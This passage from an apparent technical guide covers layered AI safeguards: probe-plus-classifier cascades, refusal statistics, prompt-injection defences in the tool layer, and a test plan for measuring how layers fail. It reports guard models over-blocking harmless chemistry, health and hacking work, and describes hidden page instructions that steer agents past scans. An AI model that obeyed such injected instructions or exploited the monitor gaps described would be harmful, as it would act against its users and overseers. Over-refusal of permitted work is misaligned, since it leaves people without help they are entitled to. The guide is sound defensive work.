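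*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares a rebuilt version of that system with three newer designs. The newest starts with a *probe*, a classifier that needs very little compute and reads the protected model's internal activity as that model writes. The probe checks everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier. The software then combines the two scores. In the table, a serious failure is a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

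| Design | Relative computing cost | Serious failures per million test attempts | Requests refused in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on the request and the answer | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One check on the request and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| A cheap check, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then the probe and a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

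The saving is large because the first layer uses little compute and only passes suspicious cases on, so it can raise many false alarms without causing much harm. Other developers can copy this design. Pairing the probe with a classifier also worked better than pairing two ordinary classifiers, because the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. The probe and the classifier learned from the same kind of data, so reading a different signal can reduce this correlation without different training data.

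The evidence for fewer serious failures is weaker. Testers found 13 in the oldest design and one in the newest, but they made far fewer attempts on the newest. If the newest design failed at the same rate as the oldest, they would have expected to find three or four, with about a one-in-nine chance of finding one or none.

Anthropic describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. However, the rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the like-for-like reduction is about a third. The two middle designs refused even less. The 0.05% includes correct refusals, so the share of traffic refused by mistake is probably lower.

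Averages like these can hide large losses for specialists. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that, in tests, the first version wrongly blocked 1.5% of ordinary chemistry questions but 26.05% of expert-level ones. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes at the same level of protection.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had broader safeguards that also covered hacking. When they were triggered, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes an early figure from Anthropic that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch. Outside testers saw a much larger effect on specialised work. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% with the safeguards on. On a test of long agent tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% when Fable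 answered and 17.6% when the safeguards switched models. Switching models is therefore a milder error than refusing, but it still lowers performance.

Everyday health questions were among those that triggered Fable 5's biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an August update that cut biology-related switches by about 85%, and gave interpreting lab results and understanding symptoms as examples of what would improve. The size of the reduction suggests that the original setting was far too strict for ordinary users. For hacking, Anthropic deliberately kept a wide safety margin in Fable 5.1 and accepted that its classifiers would still block some harmless work.

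### Assigning layers to the three problems

The table gives a first and a second layer for each problem, chosen so that they use different information or work in different ways.

| Problem | First layer | Reason | Second layer | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user wants harmful help | A model trained to refuse, including while it searches | The request is the best evidence of what the user wants | A guard model that checks the request and the draft answer together | It covers harm from memory as well as from pages |
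| An innocent question leads to a bad page | Selection of sources, in the index or at the retriever | The request gives no warning | A check of the draft answer against other sources and the user's details | It can catch a false page that looks respectable, or advice that is wrong for this person |
| Prompt injection | Fixed rules in the tool layer | Persuasive wording on a page can't change a rule | A model trained to resist injections, helped by a scan of the pages | It protects the answer, which rules about actions don't |

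The two layers for the first problem don't include a page filter because so many of the pages are useful to other people, and training generally did better than query or page filters when researchers compared them. A developer who trains a model from scratch can also filter dangerous subjects out of its training data and add circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues found complement each other.

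The order in which an agent works can strengthen the second layer a little. The answer filter that Nawal and colleagues tested let through harmful answers to about 4.3% of harmful requests with the two-turn fetch, compared with 5.1% with the ordinary fetch.

For prompt injection, a fixed rule comes before the trained model because the rule still works when a new attack deceives the model. But models are improving quickly. Anthropic reported that, in its agent safety tests, Claude Opus 5 improved most in resisting injections.

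### A health assistant with a curated corpus

Suppose a hospital offers an assistant that searches only clinical guidelines and pages its staff have approved. It can't browse the web, use email or contact an outside server. These restrictions deal with most of the prompt injection problem before any model is involved. A hidden instruction in an uploaded document might still corrupt an answer, but it couldn't make the assistant send anything out.

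When the mother asks what will soothe her six-month-old's cough, source selection keeps out the blog that recommends honey for babies. But the corpus may correctly include a guideline that recommends honey for older children, so the second layer has to check the draft answer against the baby's age. The developer can use a model for most of these checks and write fixed rules for a few well-known dangers, such as honey before the first birthday, because a fixed rule won't miss the same cases the model does.

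If the corpus has no relevant page, the assistant may answer from memory. Software can check whether each medical statement cites an approved page, and label any that doesn't. The user then knows which advice the hospital has reviewed.

Harmful requests are the hardest part, because a strict guard model can do more damage than it prevents. Suppose the assistant receives 10,000 questions a day, 20 of them from people who want harmful help. Refusal training stops 16 of these. A guard model that misses 70% of the other four would stop about one more. At a wrongful-block rate of 5%, it would also block about 490 harmless questions. At 0.05%, it would block about five, but a general-purpose classifier that achieves this rate on ordinary traffic will probably do worse on medical questions.

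The hospital should therefore limit the guard model to a few subjects that could lead to severe harm, such as making toxins, and let the main model handle the rest. A nurse who asks about a paracetamol overdose needs an answer, and a person in distress needs a helpline and a careful reply instead of a bare refusal.

### A research agent on the open web

For a general research agent, the developer should start instead with the tool layer. Suppose a user asks an agent with access to her mailbox to compare three hotels and email the result to her sister. Because the user has specified the recipient, a rule can allow one message to the sister and block every other address. All page requests, including those from the browser and the command line, should pass through the same checkpoint.

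An invented example shows why this comes first. If one page in 1,000 contains a hidden instruction and the agent reads 50 pages for each task, it meets one in about 5% of tasks. A page scan that misses 10% of these instructions reduces this to about 0.5%. If the agent obeys 5% of the instructions that get through, it takes an unwanted action in about one task in 4,000. But the scan and the agent are both language models reading the same text, so the same instructions may deceive both. If the agent obeys half of the instructions that the scan misses, the rate rises to about one task in 400.

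If the developer also adds a rule that stops 99% of forbidden messages however the attacker words the page, an unwanted message gets out in only about one task in 40,000, even with the overlap. But the page may still mislead the model into recommending the attacker's hotel in one task in 400. The rule doesn't prevent that, so the developer still needs the other two layers.

To guard against misleading pages, the agent should read several sources and check who owns them, because three hotel-review sites with the same owner provide less evidence than two unrelated ones.

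The combined layers may still fail to stop the man who wants his former partner's messages. If he states his aim, a model trained to refuse during search should stop him, and a guard model that checks the draft answer may catch the request if the first model doesn't. If he asks only about account recovery, the conversation contains nothing for any layer to detect. The remaining defence is outside the agent, such as a messaging service that alerts the woman to a login from a new device. A developer should record this as a risk the agent doesn't cover, rather than add another text classifier and assume it helps.

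### A test plan for the whole system

Testing layers separately can give wrong estimates of how often the whole system will block harmless requests, as well as of how much harm it will allow. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven layers around a small, old model. Combining the layers' separate results predicted that the assembled system would refuse 60% of harmless test requests, but it refused 83%. The developer therefore has to run the complete agent, in a test environment with no real accounts or live recipients.

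1. **Collect the cases.** Include openly harmful requests and the same aims in innocent words, along with harmless and borderline requests on similar subjects. Add innocent questions that lead to bad pages, and ordinary tasks whose pages contain hidden instructions.
2. **Plant known pages.** Put labelled pages in the index, or have the tool layer insert them into live results. Some should be harmful and others should be harmless pages that look suspicious, such as a poison centre's advice. Try to reach each forbidden page through every tool.
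3. **Run the agent with everything on, then switch off one layer at a time.** Use the same cases each time and repeat them, because a model's answers vary.
4. **Score answers with and without tool calls separately.** Record every call, including those that accompany a written refusal.
5. **Repeat after each update.** This applies to the model, the guard models, the index, the blocklists and the standing instructions.

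A developer cannot simply switch off refusal in a finished model. To test the later layers without it, the developer can use a version of the model from before safety training, if one is available. Otherwise, the developer can send saved harmful queries, pages and draft answers straight to those layers, as if the model had failed to refuse. This also shows how many actual refusal failures the next layer catches.

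The results might look like this invented example.

| Setting | Harmful cases that succeeded | Harmless requests that failed |
|---|---|---|
| All layers on | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| Refusal off | 19.0% | 4.0% |
| Page filter off | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Answer check off | 9.0% | 5.0% |
| Tool rules off | 7.0% | 5.5% |

The page filter lowers the rate of harm by half a percentage point and makes another 3% of harmless requests fail, so it is worth keeping only if the harm it stops is very severe. Switching off one layer at a time can also give misleading results. If two guard models catch the same cases, removing either one changes almost nothing, even though removing both could be disastrous. A developer who wants to drop two layers should first test the agent with both switched off.

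A combination must pass about 300 test cases without a failure to show that its failure rate is below 1%, so small tests can't show that it rarely fails. Each of the three problems needs its own set of cases.

People should check a sample of the scores. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. For the same reason, using the guard model to score the agent would make the layers look better than they are.

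The developer should also decide beforehand how to count cases that a layer sends to a person. One of Yang's judges missed 1.4% of the harmful actions if those cases counted as caught, and 9.8% if they didn't. The lower figure is justified only if someone reviews the cases before the agent acts.

Yang's results also show why the system should be retested after an update. As a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of the 560 harmful actions and raised false alarms on 76 of 379 harmless ones. Sonnet 5 missed 95 and raised four false alarms. An earlier run that he recorded as Sonnet 4.6, with different instructions and larger batches, gave 38 misses and six false alarms. A newer model isn't necessarily a better judge, and changing the instructions may matter as much as changing the model. The test log should record which model replied, because Yang requested Claude Opus 5 but got Opus 4.8 in 50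 of 112 batches.

### Results that should lead to a redesign

Some failures call for a change of threshold, but others mean that a layer is in the wrong place or has the wrong information. These results should prompt a redesign:

- **A forbidden page or action gets through by another route.** One case is enough. The developer should close the route before adjusting any filter, because the other measurements don't apply while the agent can go around the checks.
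- **A hidden instruction causes a serious action.** If only the model's training stood in the way, the limit belongs in the tool layer.
- **Most of the remaining harm occurs without a tool call.** A better page filter can't reduce it. The developer should improve refusal or check the finished answers.
- **The second layer does much worse on what the first one missed than it does overall.** A filter that misses 40% of all harmful cases but 70% of those that got past refusal needs different information, such as the user's original message or the account's history. Another model reading the same text will probably share the weakness.
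- **Switching a layer off barely changes the harm but restores many harmless requests.** The developer should remove it, or limit it to the subjects where it does catch something.
- **One group bears most of the wrongful blocks.** The subject that group asks about needs its own threshold, a better guard model or access for verified staff.
- **The complete system blocks many harmless requests that no layer blocks alone.** The layers are interfering with one another, so the developer should add them back one at a time to find the pair responsible.
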